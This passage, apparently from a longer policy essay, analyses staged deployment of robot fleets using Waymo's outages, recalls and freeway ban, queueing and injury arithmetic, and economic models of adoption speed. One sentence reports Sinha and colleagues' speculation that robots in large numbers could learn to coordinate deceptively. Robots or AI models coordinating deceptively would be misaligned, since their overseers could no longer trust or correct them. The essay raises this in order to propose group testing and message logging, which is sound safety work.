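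SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a March 2026 city hearing, reports at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. (Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops rather than cars.) At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency crews 31 times and that one crew waited 53 minutes for an answer.

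This kind of shortage can easily go unnoticed in a pilot. Suppose ten robots share two remote helpers, and each request takes a helper two minutes. On a normal day, each robot sends about one request an hour. During a power cut, it sends one after every 12 minutes of work. Even then, a standard queueing calculation shows that a robot stops for only about three minutes per request on average.

The company then expands to 1,000 robots and 50 helpers. On a normal day about 33 of the helpers are busy, so the staffing looks adequate. In a power cut, however, each robot works for 12 minutes before it stops and waits for an answer, and the 50 helpers can deal with only 25 requests a minute. At that rate, it takes 40 minutes to answer one request from each of the 1,000 robots. The average stop is therefore 28 minutes, and about 700 robots are standing still at any moment.

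The pilot looked safe because it had four times as many helpers per robot as the large fleet. A trial with 20 robots, one helper and a simulated power cut would have produced almost the same delays as the large fleet. The developer could therefore find this failure before expanding if it tests with the staffing it plans to have later and makes all the robots need help at once.

Waymo declined to tell the March hearing how many cars each remote worker covers. In a letter to a senator the month before, it had said that about 70 workers were on duty at any given time (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*). For a fleet of around 3,000 cars, that would be one worker for every 43 cars.

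Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alarm that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a whole district as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. At the hearing, Waymo said it had given its hotline staff more training but would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond. California has since required robotaxi companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and allowed local officials to order every car out of an emergency zone, according to Sierra Daily News.

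Humanoids that share remote helpers could fail in the same way, and they may share chargers too. Waymo started calling cars back at about 3 p.m. that day because its own depots had lost power. Suppose 100 humanoids take turns at 25 chargers, and a full charge takes an hour. After a long power cut, all 100 would need charging at once, and the last 25 would wait three hours. A two-legged robot would have to sit down somewhere out of the way before its battery ran low.

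Corridors are another shared resource. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car separately. Several humanoids stuck in a hospital corridor could block a bed or an evacuation. Staff might push a wheeled robot aside, but a heavy two-legged one that is still balancing could fall on them. A hospital could limit how many robots enter a corridor and hold drills in which all of them stop.

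Sinha and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that robots in large numbers might learn to coordinate deceptively. The evidence they cite comes from language models and simple trained agents. Tests on single robots would not reveal such coordination, so developers would need to test groups and record what the robots send one another.

### One bad update in every robot

Robots that run the same software have the same faults. Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. An older feature was meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out. All 3,067 cars with the software had the fault, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*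 (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

Broad deployment began in mid-September, about four weeks after the release, and the first known event followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. The company replaced the software between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions during those 56 days.

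The lag may have been longer. In November 2026 the agency began investigating whether the repair had worked, because most of the school-bus violations happened after Waymo reported finishing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The injury formula assumes that failures come one at a time, as the school-bus events did, so that the first can act as a warning. That assumption is false if a bad update makes the robots fail together.

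Suppose an update reaches every robot within an hour, and they all restart at the end of that hour. A mistake in the restart makes one robot in 1,000 fall onto somebody. With 100 robots, the expected number of injuries is 0.1, and there is a 90% chance that nobody gets hurt. With 100,000 robots, the expected number is 100, and they all happen within a few seconds.

If the same 100 injuries were spread evenly over an hour, the first would come after 36 seconds on average. A developer who halted the fleet one minute later would limit the total to about 2.7. When the injuries are simultaneous, the expected number is *pN*, where *p* is each robot's chance of hurting someone and *N* is the number of robots that restart. This number does not depend on how quickly the developer responds, so even an instant halt after the first injury would not prevent the others.

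The developer can still reduce *N* by sending the update in batches and waiting between them. The table assumes that one injury is enough to stop the update.

| Batch | Robots | Chance that the update gets this far | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 88,900 | 0.002% | less than 0.01 |

The total is 4.3 injuries instead of 100. If the restart also causes nine harmless stumbles for every injury, and the developer treats each stumble as a warning, the total falls to about 0.5. Near misses are therefore much more useful here than for a common fault in a fleet that has already grown.

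Staggered deployment limits the harm from a fault only if the fault appears before the next batch is released. A fault that depends on a particular date, a lost network connection or a rare object can go unnoticed in every batch and then affect the whole fleet. Waymo's fault appeared only near stopped school buses, and the company found it after the broad release. Developers can look for some of these faults by setting the robots' clocks forward or disconnecting the network in a laboratory. They can also leave some robots on the older version for a while, so that a fault in the new version does not disable all of them.

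A stop circuit that software cannot change gives further protection. In the simplest version, a button cuts power to the motors without going through a computer. A two-legged robot would then fall, so a better circuit might allow the robot two seconds to sit down before cutting the power, whatever its controller does. After a bad update, the robot could still do harm in those two seconds. Limiting the motor current during that time would reduce the force it could apply, but it would still need enough current to lower itself safely.

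An emergency stop button only helps if someone can reach it, and a person under a fallen robot may not be able to. Fixed limits on force and speed work even when nobody notices the fault. But they also restrict useful work, so they are easier to accept on a light household robot than on one that lifts heavy boxes.

Security flaws can be shared faults too, but an attacker can choose when to exploit them. A clean record is almost no evidence that a fleet is secure, because nobody may have tried to attack it yet. An attacker who would work hard to compromise 100,000 robots may have no interest in a hundred.

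Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies of humanoid security and identified 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences. They scored the security of three existing robots at between 39.9% and 79.5%. The scores depend partly on estimates of how likely each attack is, so small differences mean little, but a gap of about 40 points suggests that the makers took very different amounts of care. Most earlier research examined one part of a robot at a time, although a weakness in one part can spread to others. The review also found that the channels that deliver updates can expose robots to attack.

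The review found no major public attack on humanoids at the time of writing. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in several Unitree models that could let an attack spread from robot to robot without human help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

Outside security testers could examine a robot before each expansion, when repairs are still relatively easy. Digital signatures let a robot reject an update that did not come from its maker, but they don't prevent the maker's own mistakes. A stop circuit outside the software is useful against both unauthorized updates and mistakes by the maker.

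### When the surroundings change

By December 2025, Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, but it had opened freeway rides to the public only the month before. The company knew freeways would be different. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, mentioned higher speeds, construction and police activity.

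Within five months, Waymo cars had trouble with freeway construction. On 11 and 19 April 2026, they drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix a total of six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed from 25 June.

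In September, Waymo extended freeway rides to Austin. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more cases of cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered them a few days later.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered a closure on 5 November and one that had tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets on the day of the ban. On 20 November the company was still working on a repair, and it said the closed-lane cases had caused no collisions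 or injuries, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times).

Waymo had therefore identified freeway construction as a hazard, but its tests had not shown what its cars would do in all these closures. The cars' response was the unforeseen part of the failure. A hazard analysis can include a hazard and still omit the specific way a robot will fail when it encounters it.

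The 13 cases in April and May fell on only three dates. Several cars with the same software met the same kind of closure and made the same mistake, so the cases were not independent and are statistically closer to three pieces of evidence. Waymo could have protected the other cars if it had recognised the first entry and closed the route to them within minutes.

Staging limited the harm, because Waymo could withdraw from freeways and keep its city service of more than half a million rides a week. Its weakness was the decision to return, since Waymo twice resumed freeway driving after a repair and its cars had trouble with closures again. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company must now show the state that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A general record of safe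 miles could not replace this requirement, which addresses the specific failure. Koopman told The New York Times that the ban was firmer than earlier responses and "a good thing", as quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

Waymo's cars showed a similar weakness in bad weather. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better sensors alone would not have solved the problem, because the car had already detected the water.

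A humanoid that moves from a warehouse to a hospital will meet temporary changes such as a wet floor, a ladder across a corridor or a fire drill. Some of these will be harder for it to handle than roadworks are for a self-driving car, because road crews use fairly standard cones and signs, while a cleaner may leave only a bucket. But a humanoid walks slowly, so it may have time to stop and wait for help. Developers could create these disturbances on purpose during the first weeks at a new kind of site, with someone ready to stop the robot. After any failure, the robot should have to pass a test of the same situation before it returns to work.

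### Habits that take months to form

*California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) recounts two crashes that the person supervising the car did not prevent. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian. That June, a Waymo minivan crashed after its driver fell asleep and accidentally switched off the self-driving software, which shows that supervision can fail completely.

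Supervisors can become less attentive as a robot becomes more reliable. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake every ten hours, and its supervisor misses 1% of them. In 1,000 hours, the robot makes 100 mistakes and the supervisor misses one. A year later, the robot makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 hours, but the supervisor has grown used to seeing none and misses 20%. The supervisor now misses two mistakes instead of one, even though the robot is ten times as reliable.

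Early trials are unlikely to reveal complacency among supervisors. The first supervisors are often engineers who expect the robot to fail, and its frequent mistakes keep them alert. Adding more robots does not help much. In one day, 100,000 robots accumulate as many robot-hours as 100 robots do in 1,000 days, but supervisors do not become complacent in a day. For harms that depend on people's habits, the number of months matters more than the number of robot-hours.

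A developer could test supervisors by occasionally making a robot hesitate or drift off course harmlessly. It could record how many of these planted faults supervisors notice, and how quickly, to see whether their attention is declining. If attention fell below the level assumed in the safety case, the developer could shorten shifts, give each supervisor fewer robots or postpone the next stage. The faults would have to be varied, or supervisors would learn to recognise the test.

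Users may also come to rely on a robot too much. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) argue that a humanoid's appearance and movements lead people to credit it with understanding and social skills it may not have. People can then misuse the robot, or lose trust in it when it disappoints them. In one experiment described by Surve and colleagues, participants gave sensitive information to a humanoid and let it persuade them to gamble their winnings.

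That experiment concerned deliberate manipulation, so it is only indirect evidence about ordinary use over many months. Still, if a household robot fetches the right medicine every day for half a year, the family may stop reading the label. A developer could revisit its first households after six and twelve months, check whether they still take their original precautions, and compare them with new users. 1X's employees would be a convenient first group.

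### Would faster release be better?

Defenders of staged deployment can argue that failures a small fleet cannot show call for additional measures, such as drills, staggered updates and planted faults, rather than faster expansion. A developer that expands sooner to learn from a larger fleet may discover a failure earlier, but only after exposing many more people to it.

The reply is convincing for bad updates, because the number of simultaneous injuries grows in proportion to the number of robots and there is no time to react. It is even stronger for inattentive supervisors and over-reliant users, because those problems take months to develop whatever the size of the fleet. Entering many new places at once would probably reveal some problems sooner. But Waymo's 13 freeway cases in April and May came from just two metropolitan areas, and opening more would have exposed other construction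 crews to the same fault.

The reply is weaker for failures that arise when many robots share something. Drills and simulations include only the disturbances somebody thought of, and a developer may have to run a larger fleet to discover the rest. Running a small fleet for longer is a poor alternative. If a power cut as large as San Francisco's happens once in five years, a 100-day stage has only about a 5% chance of including one. Even then, ten robots with plenty of helpers might get through it without trouble. This is a reason to keep expanding once the drills have gone well, though it does not justify skipping stages.

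Added precautions can also cause failures. Waymo introduced confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. They were sensible for a small fleet, but they held up its cars when hundreds sent them on the same evening. A developer who adds a human check, a remote stop or an automatic pause therefore has to test it again at the scale of the next stage before relying on it.

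## How fast to expand: the value of learning and the cost of delay

Developers learn about their robots' faults from use, which is called learning by doing, and with the passage of time, which is called learning by waiting. A larger fleet speeds up learning by doing, so faults are found sooner, but it does not speed up learning by waiting.

Developers find rare grasp failures sooner when more robots are working. If a hand drops one object in 10,000 and each robot makes 500 grasps a day, ten robots drop an object every two days on average, while 1,000 robots drop 50 a day. Joint wear depends on how long each robot has worked, so adding robots does not reveal it sooner. If a knee gear starts to slip after 4,000 hours of walking, a robot that works ten hours a day reaches that point after 400 days. Suppose the company expands from 100 robots to 10,000 on day 200. The first hundred would have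 worked 200,000 hours in total but only 2,000 hours each, so the company would put the same gear into 9,900 more robots before the fault had appeared.

The company can get an earlier warning by running a few robots round the clock, because each one then reaches 4,000 hours in 167 days. But this doesn't make corrosion happen faster or owners come to rely on a robot sooner. A gate therefore needs a minimum number of months as well as a minimum number of robot-hours.

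Economists also use "learning by doing" to mean getting better with practice. Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two meanings in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*. A bigger investment may show sooner whether a project is good without making it better. The case for releasing robots quickly relies on both kinds of learning, but mostly on getting better with practice.

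### The data argument for speed

Robots in ordinary homes and workplaces encounter the loose rugs, odd drawer handles and interruptions they must learn to deal with. Developers can use recordings of these encounters to train better software, and a company with more robots collects recordings faster. This is the best argument for 1X's view that more robots are the fastest path to physical AI. Better software may also make robots safer, since a robot that drops fewer things hurts fewer people. If so, a slow release could lead to more injuries in the long run. It could also delay help for people who need it now, such as someone who can no longer lift a laundry basket.

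In *Tips For Building and Deploying Robots*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who worked on the Roomba vacuum cleaner at iRobot, explains why such recordings are cheap to label. A robot doing real work is connected to the workplace's own records, which provide many of the labels that video usually needs before it is useful for training. If the stock system shows that a worker took a box of filters from the robot's top shelf at 10:14, the video from 10:14 shows what that looks like. Brooks doubts that the data collected so far through a popular alternative, in which people wear sensors while doing physical tasks, will lead to useful robots.

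Brooks's own example, however, comes from Robust AI, whose robots work in real warehouses and factories that are closed to the public. 1X is also starting with its employees' homes, and it trains its software in many parallel simulations. So a developer can gather a lot of data before the public comes near its robots.

Private sites can easily match customers' homes in hours of recordings, but less easily in variety. A thousand robots that work ten hours a day in mock-up homes produce 10,000 robot-hours of recordings a day, as many as 10,000 customers who each use a robot for an hour. If one home in 1,000 contains an object that confuses the robot, a company with 100 mock-up homes has only about a 10% chance of including such an object, while about ten of the 10,000 customers would have one.

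But variety depends on the number of homes, not the number of robots. A hundred robots that each moved to a new volunteer's home every week, with a supervisor present, would visit 5,200 homes in a year and almost certainly encounter the confusing object. Moving and supervising them would be expensive, and a week is too short to show how a family's habits change. Still, the need for varied data is a much better reason to place robots in many homes than to have many robots in use at once.

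### Lives lost by waiting for perfect cars

The best-known estimate of the cost of delay concerns self-driving cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that compares yearly road deaths in a future with self-driving cars and one without them.

The model calculates how many people would die under assumptions that its user supplies. These assumptions cover how much people will drive, how much safer ordinary cars will become, when self-driving cars will arrive, how fast they will spread, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether older ones can receive improvements.

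RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer than today's drivers by 2035 | Little left to make |
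| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| US lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting therefore leads to about half a million more deaths. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the short term in most. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the full report found this whether the stricter policy required cars to be 75% or 90% safer than human drivers.

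The early cars save few lives. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, so cars that are 10% safer would prevent about 37 deaths a year if they drove 1% of the miles. Cars that are 90% safer would prevent about 27,000 if they drove 80% of the miles. Early introduction is valuable in the model because it leads sooner to much safer cars driving most of the miles.

Kalra and Groves's result is weaker evidence against staged deployment than it looks, because they compared starting early with starting late, and a developer can start early and still expand in small steps. Even in their early scenario, self-driving cars take 40 years to reach 80% of miles driven. Starting small also limits the harm from misjudgements. If the first cars turned out to be 10% more dangerous than human drivers instead of 10% safer, they would cause about 37 extra deaths a year at 1% of miles, but nearly 3,000 at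 80%.

Kalra told RAND that the right safety threshold for driverless cars probably lies between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She also said there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of the robotics company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless car, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

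### Do robots save lives too?

The half-million figure depends on how deadly driving already is, because a self-driving car replaces a human driver who might have killed someone. Folding laundry by hand hurts almost nobody, so nearly any injury a laundry-folding humanoid causes is an additional one. Delaying most household robots mainly deprives people of time and convenience.

Those losses still matter, as a rough example shows. 1X offers NEO by subscription for $499 a month, or about $6,000 a year. A household that values its free time at $15 an hour breaks even if the robot saves it nearly eight hours a week. If NEO saves ten hours a week, the household's net benefit is about $1,800 a year. A 100-day delay would therefore cost 10,000 such households about $5 million in total, excluding the maker's lost profit.

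If each robot works ten hours a week and has a fault that injures someone once in 100,000 robot-hours, the same 10,000 robots would cause about 14 injuries in those 100 days. Waiting would avoid them at a cost of about $350,000 each, which is reasonable for a fractured skull but very high for a bruise. If there is only a 10% chance that the fault exists, the expected cost is $3.5 million per injury avoided. A developer therefore needs to know how severe the likely injuries are before deciding how long a stage should last, and stages can be shorter for a light robot than for a heavy one. A small vacuum cleaner is very unlikely to crush anyone, and iRobot's first batch of Roombas was 70,000, according to Brooks.

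Some robots take over dangerous work, such as entering burning buildings, handling radioactive waste or lifting patients. The RAND argument applies better to these robots, because delay leaves people doing work that injures them. Fires and nuclear sites, unlike hospital wards, also have few bystanders, which makes them good places to expand early.

Even if robots reduce total harm, they may hurt different people from the ones they help. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical in which self-driving cars cut yearly US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all the dead are children hit by speeding cars at marked crossings near schools. Few people would call that a success. Koopman proposes treating safety as a set of separate requirements, one of which is that no identifiable group faces a substantially higher risk than before. A household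 robot saves its owner time, but visiting grandchildren and frail relatives bear much of the risk, so the $5 million and the 14 injuries would fall partly on different people.

*AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an argument that compares road tests of self-driving cars with drug trials. A company testing a cancer drug could not escape the rules by saying that some of its patients would have died of cancer anyway. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who excuses carelessness now by pointing to lives saved later. But it doesn't justify keeping robots off the market until they are perfect, because drug companies also give new drugs to people before they know all the effects, starting with small groups.

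### A two-year example

Whether a company should start with a small deployment depends on how a fault is discovered and whether the company can withdraw the robots afterwards.

Suppose a company plans a fleet of 100,000 robots that would produce $100 million of benefit a year. There is a 25% chance that the robots have a serious fault, in which case the full fleet would also cause $300 million of harm a year, for a net loss of $200 million. In the first year, the company deploys a fraction *x* of the fleet. If there is a fault, it comes to light by the end of that year with probability *s*. If no fault has come to light, the company deploys the whole fleet in the second year. If one has, the company would like to withdraw its robots but cannot, perhaps because its customers now depend on them.

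In millions of dollars, and without discounting the second year, the expected value is:

25*x* + 75 − 50(1 − *s*) − 50*sx*

The first term is the expected net benefit in the first year. The second is the $100 million that a faultless fleet earns in the second year, multiplied by the 75% chance that the fleet is faultless. The third is the expected loss if the fault stays hidden and the company expands. The last is the expected loss from robots that the company cannot withdraw, which is zero if it can withdraw them.

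| How a fault comes to light in the first year | Best start if withdrawal is possible | Value | Best start if it is not | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does not (*s* = 0) | 100% | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| With time alone, for certain (*s* = 1) | 100% | 100 | No robots | 75 |
| In proportion to the fleet (*s* = *x*) | 100% | 100 | 75% | 53 |
| Quickly, even in a small fleet (*s* = 1 − e^(−50*x*)) | 100% | 100 | 9% | 72 |

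If the company can always withdraw the robots, it should deploy all of them at once, because the expected benefit in the first year is positive and it can stop if it discovers a fault. If it cannot withdraw them, and the fault would be revealed with time even without deployment, it should wait a year. Waiting is worth $75 million, compared with $50 million for deploying all of them immediately. The extra $25 million is an option value, meaning the value of being able to decide after the evidence arrives, which the company gives up if it deploys everything at the start.

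The last row shows why a company would deploy in stages. The fault would appear an average of 50 times a year in a full fleet, so it would appear four or five times in 9% of the fleet. The company therefore learns nearly everything it needs while risking only 9,000 robots. A small start is worthwhile even when a fault is likely. If the chance of a fault is 60%, it is best to start with about 7% of the fleet, which has an expected value of about $23 million, whereas starting with the full fleet has an expected loss of $160 million.

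The figures are expected values, so a 25% chance of $300 million in harm counts as no worse than a sure loss of $75 million. People who give large disasters more weight than this would start with a smaller deployment, even when withdrawal is possible.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), by two MIT economists, studies the same problem over many periods and with a company that a regulator cannot fully trust. It covers technology in general, with AI companies as the main example.

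In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and raising its level, which could be the number of robots in use, increases the benefit or harm. Information about whether it is good or bad arrives both as the level rises and as time passes. Restraint has option value because the level can never fall, as in the two-year example.

The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing than society to take risks because it bears less of the harm or receives a larger share of the gains. Suppose it would bear only a quarter of society's net loss. With a 25% chance of a fault, starting at full scale is then worth $125 million to the company over two years, compared with $75 million for waiting. The company will therefore deploy everything at once, whichever row of the table applies.

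An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the level of deployment in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The company can expand up to the cap without paying anything, but cannot exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has. In the last row of the table, the cap is 9,000 robots in the first year. In the second year, it rises to 100,000 if no fault has appeared and otherwise stays at 9,000.

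Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that no other rule in a large class, including taxes, gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the company learns or how much its interests differ from society's. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the best the regulator can do is choose the level itself, which the cap achieves. If the company knows more, it may stay below the cap.

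If private tests lead the company to stay below the cap, this can only help society, because the company is the less cautious of the two. In the example, the company gains from a year's deployment whenever it puts the chance of a fault below two-thirds, while society gains only when the chance is below one-third. But if the tests indicate a 50% chance, the company still deploys up to the cap and society loses. The theorem concerns only the best worst case, so some results can still be bad.

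The second theorem concerns a regulator's temptation to change a rule after announcing it. A company that expects a change may rush or hold back to influence the new rule. When the number of possible levels is finite, as with a count of robots, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace with a better one. A tax on each new robot below the cap would give the regulator a reason to change the rule if it discouraged an expansion that the regulator had come to favour.

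In an extension of the model, waiting also gives people time to reduce the harm. A bad technology can become a good one, and a higher level of deployment doesn't make this more likely and may make it less likely. For humanoids, engineers might redesign the knee gear, hospitals might learn to work with the robots, and ISO might finish its stability standard. In the second row of the table, a 40% chance that engineers repair a fault during a year's wait would raise the value of waiting from $75 million to $85 million. Replacing a gear is also much easier in 9,000 robots than in 100,000.

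To turn the theorems into an actual cap, a regulator must estimate the chance of a fault, the size of the harm and how quickly evidence will arrive, and errors in these estimates can make the cap too high or too low. The model has only one company, so it leaves out haste caused by competition. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim that AI needs a speed limit yet, and they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. They leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. Enforcement should be easier for robots than for software, because an inspector can count robots and check their serial numbers.

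Ekström and colleagues treat this kind of expansion as an investor's problem. The investor puts money into a project that may be good or bad, cannot take it back, and learns faster with more money invested. Under certain conditions on how much more investment speeds up learning, the best plan sets a level of investment for each level of confidence that the project is good, and the investor adds money only when confidence reaches a new high. A robot company following this plan might expand when its confidence in the robots rose from 80% to 85%. If confidence then fell to 82%, the company would keep its fleet the same size until confidence rose above 85%.

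### Why two economic models give different advice

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend slow adoption. In their model, every industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may lead to a disaster, after which some industries that use it cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. People become more optimistic with each year without a disaster, even if few industries have adopted the technology.

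In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. Learning is therefore slow. The chance is still 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster, and 3.3% after 40. Half the industries that use the new technology cannot switch back to the old one after a disaster, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year.

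| Yearly improvement of the new technology | Adoption begins | Adoption is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | After about 18 years | After about 40 years |
| 3.8% | After about 9 years | After almost 60 years |

The starting dates follow from the paper's equations. Nobody adopts at first because the two technologies begin equally good, so taking the risk would bring no benefit. The faster-improving technology becomes attractive sooner, but full adoption takes longer because its growing power makes a disaster worse and its benefits lie so far in the future that a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. When the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, this result reverses and faster improvement justifies wider adoption.

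In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replies that the advice to delay depends on the assumption that time alone reveals the harm. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which wider adoption makes a harm more likely to appear. The third row of the two-year example uses Gans's version of learning by doing.

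If people can reverse adoption, learning by doing is a reason to adopt sooner. With no chance to learn, the company in the example should deploy only if the chance of a fault is below 33%, because above that the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. If a full start reveals the fault and the company can then withdraw, the limit rises to 50%. Between 33% and 50%, the company accepts an expected loss in the first year to learn whether the fault exists.

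If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes optimists, who would otherwise have deployed everything, start smaller, as in the table's 75%. It can also persuade pessimists, who would otherwise have deployed nothing, to try. With a 35% chance of a fault, for example, a start of about 46% is worth $10 million. When the chance of a fault is above roughly 38%, no start is worthwhile in this version, because a small fleet reveals too little.

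Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a fault is proportional to adoption, which simplifies the mathematics but makes small trials look less useful. Under this assumption, deploying 1% of the fleet has only a 1% chance of revealing the fault. In the table's last row, where the fault is common, the same 1% has a 39% chance. The assumption explains why the first stages in Gans's version are large, and it makes "faster adoption" sound more like a mass release than Gans intends. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends an approach close to staged deployment, with more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage.

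The two models therefore apply to different faults in the same robot. Gans's advice applies to dropped objects, failed grasps and confusing kitchens, where a developer who keeps the robots in storage learns little. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice applies to worn joints, ageing batteries and dependence on the robot, where a bigger fleet only exposes more people while everyone waits for problems to appear. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may teach people about misuse or safe use, and they leave experiments in a few industries for later work. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, but warns that they can miss how people change their behaviour in response to it.

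Both papers also contain advice that does not depend on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies adopt a technology too quickly when they bear only part of the harm, and may adopt it in the wrong order. They propose a "sandbox" in which industries with little potential for harm can use the technology freely while the others wait until a set date. For humanoids, this could mean allowing free expansion in fenced warehouses while nurseries wait. Gans recommends investing in ways to reduce harm after it appears, and finds that this can partly replace learning by doing. If a robot is too light to injure anyone badly, there is less reason to deploy a large fleet quickly to learn how often the robots fall.

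### How reversible is a robot fleet?

In the two-year example, the better choice can depend on the chance of being able to withdraw the robots. Suppose the fault will come to light with time even if no robots are deployed, and let η be the chance that the company cannot withdraw its robots afterwards. A full start is then worth 100 − 50η million dollars and waiting is worth 75 million, so the full start is better only if η is below one-half. Acemoglu and Lensman set the same quantity at exactly one-half in their example, which uses no data from robots.

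Deployment of the machines themselves is fairly easy to reverse, especially if the maker still owns them. Some buyers will refuse to give up a robot that cost them $20,000, but if customers subscribe instead, the maker can take the robot back and stop charging.

Brooks advises robot makers not to ask customers for special floors, beacons or codes on the pillars, because these add cost and delay and make the sale harder. A warehouse without these changes can also go back to human workers more easily. Humanoids have an advantage here because they need few such changes.

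Recalling the robots does not undo the injuries, however, and the models simply subtract them from the benefits. Full deployment is the best choice in the table's "withdrawal is possible" column only because the expected benefits to everyone else outweigh the injuries in the first year. A regulator who gives extra weight to severe injuries, or to people who never agreed to the risk, should not treat deployment as fully reversible just because the robots can be recalled.

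Growing dependence is the other obstacle. A nursing home that buys robots to lift patients at night may keep its full staff for the first few months, then stop replacing people who leave. After two years it may have too few trained workers to manage without the robots. If hiring and training new staff takes 90 days, the correction lag is at least 90 days, even though someone could switch the robots off in a minute. For a fleet of 100,000 robots with the common fault from the injury formula, a lag of 90 days instead of 30 raises expected injuries from 301 to 901.

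A developer can slow this process by requiring customers at each stage to keep enough trained people to work without the robots. It could test this by withdrawing the robots from each site for a day at short notice. Paying for the spare staff would reduce the savings that made customers want the robots, so the requirement is realistic for a stage of a few months but much harder to maintain for years.

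## Competition between developers and rules that bind them all

Long stages, supervised trials and spare staff cost money, and a developer that pays for them may lose customers to one that does not. Suppose two companies compete for a humanoid market worth $100 million. Each can expand in stages or rush. If both choose the same pace, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it takes 70%. Each company that rushes has a 10% chance of causing an accident so shocking that nobody buys from either company. For simplicity, a company that expands in stages never causes one.

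The expected earnings, in millions of dollars, are:

| | B expands in stages | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A expands in stages | A 50, B 50 | A 27, B 63 |
| A rushes | A 63, B 27 | A 40.5, B 40.5 |

A earns more by rushing no matter what B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and earn 40.5 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

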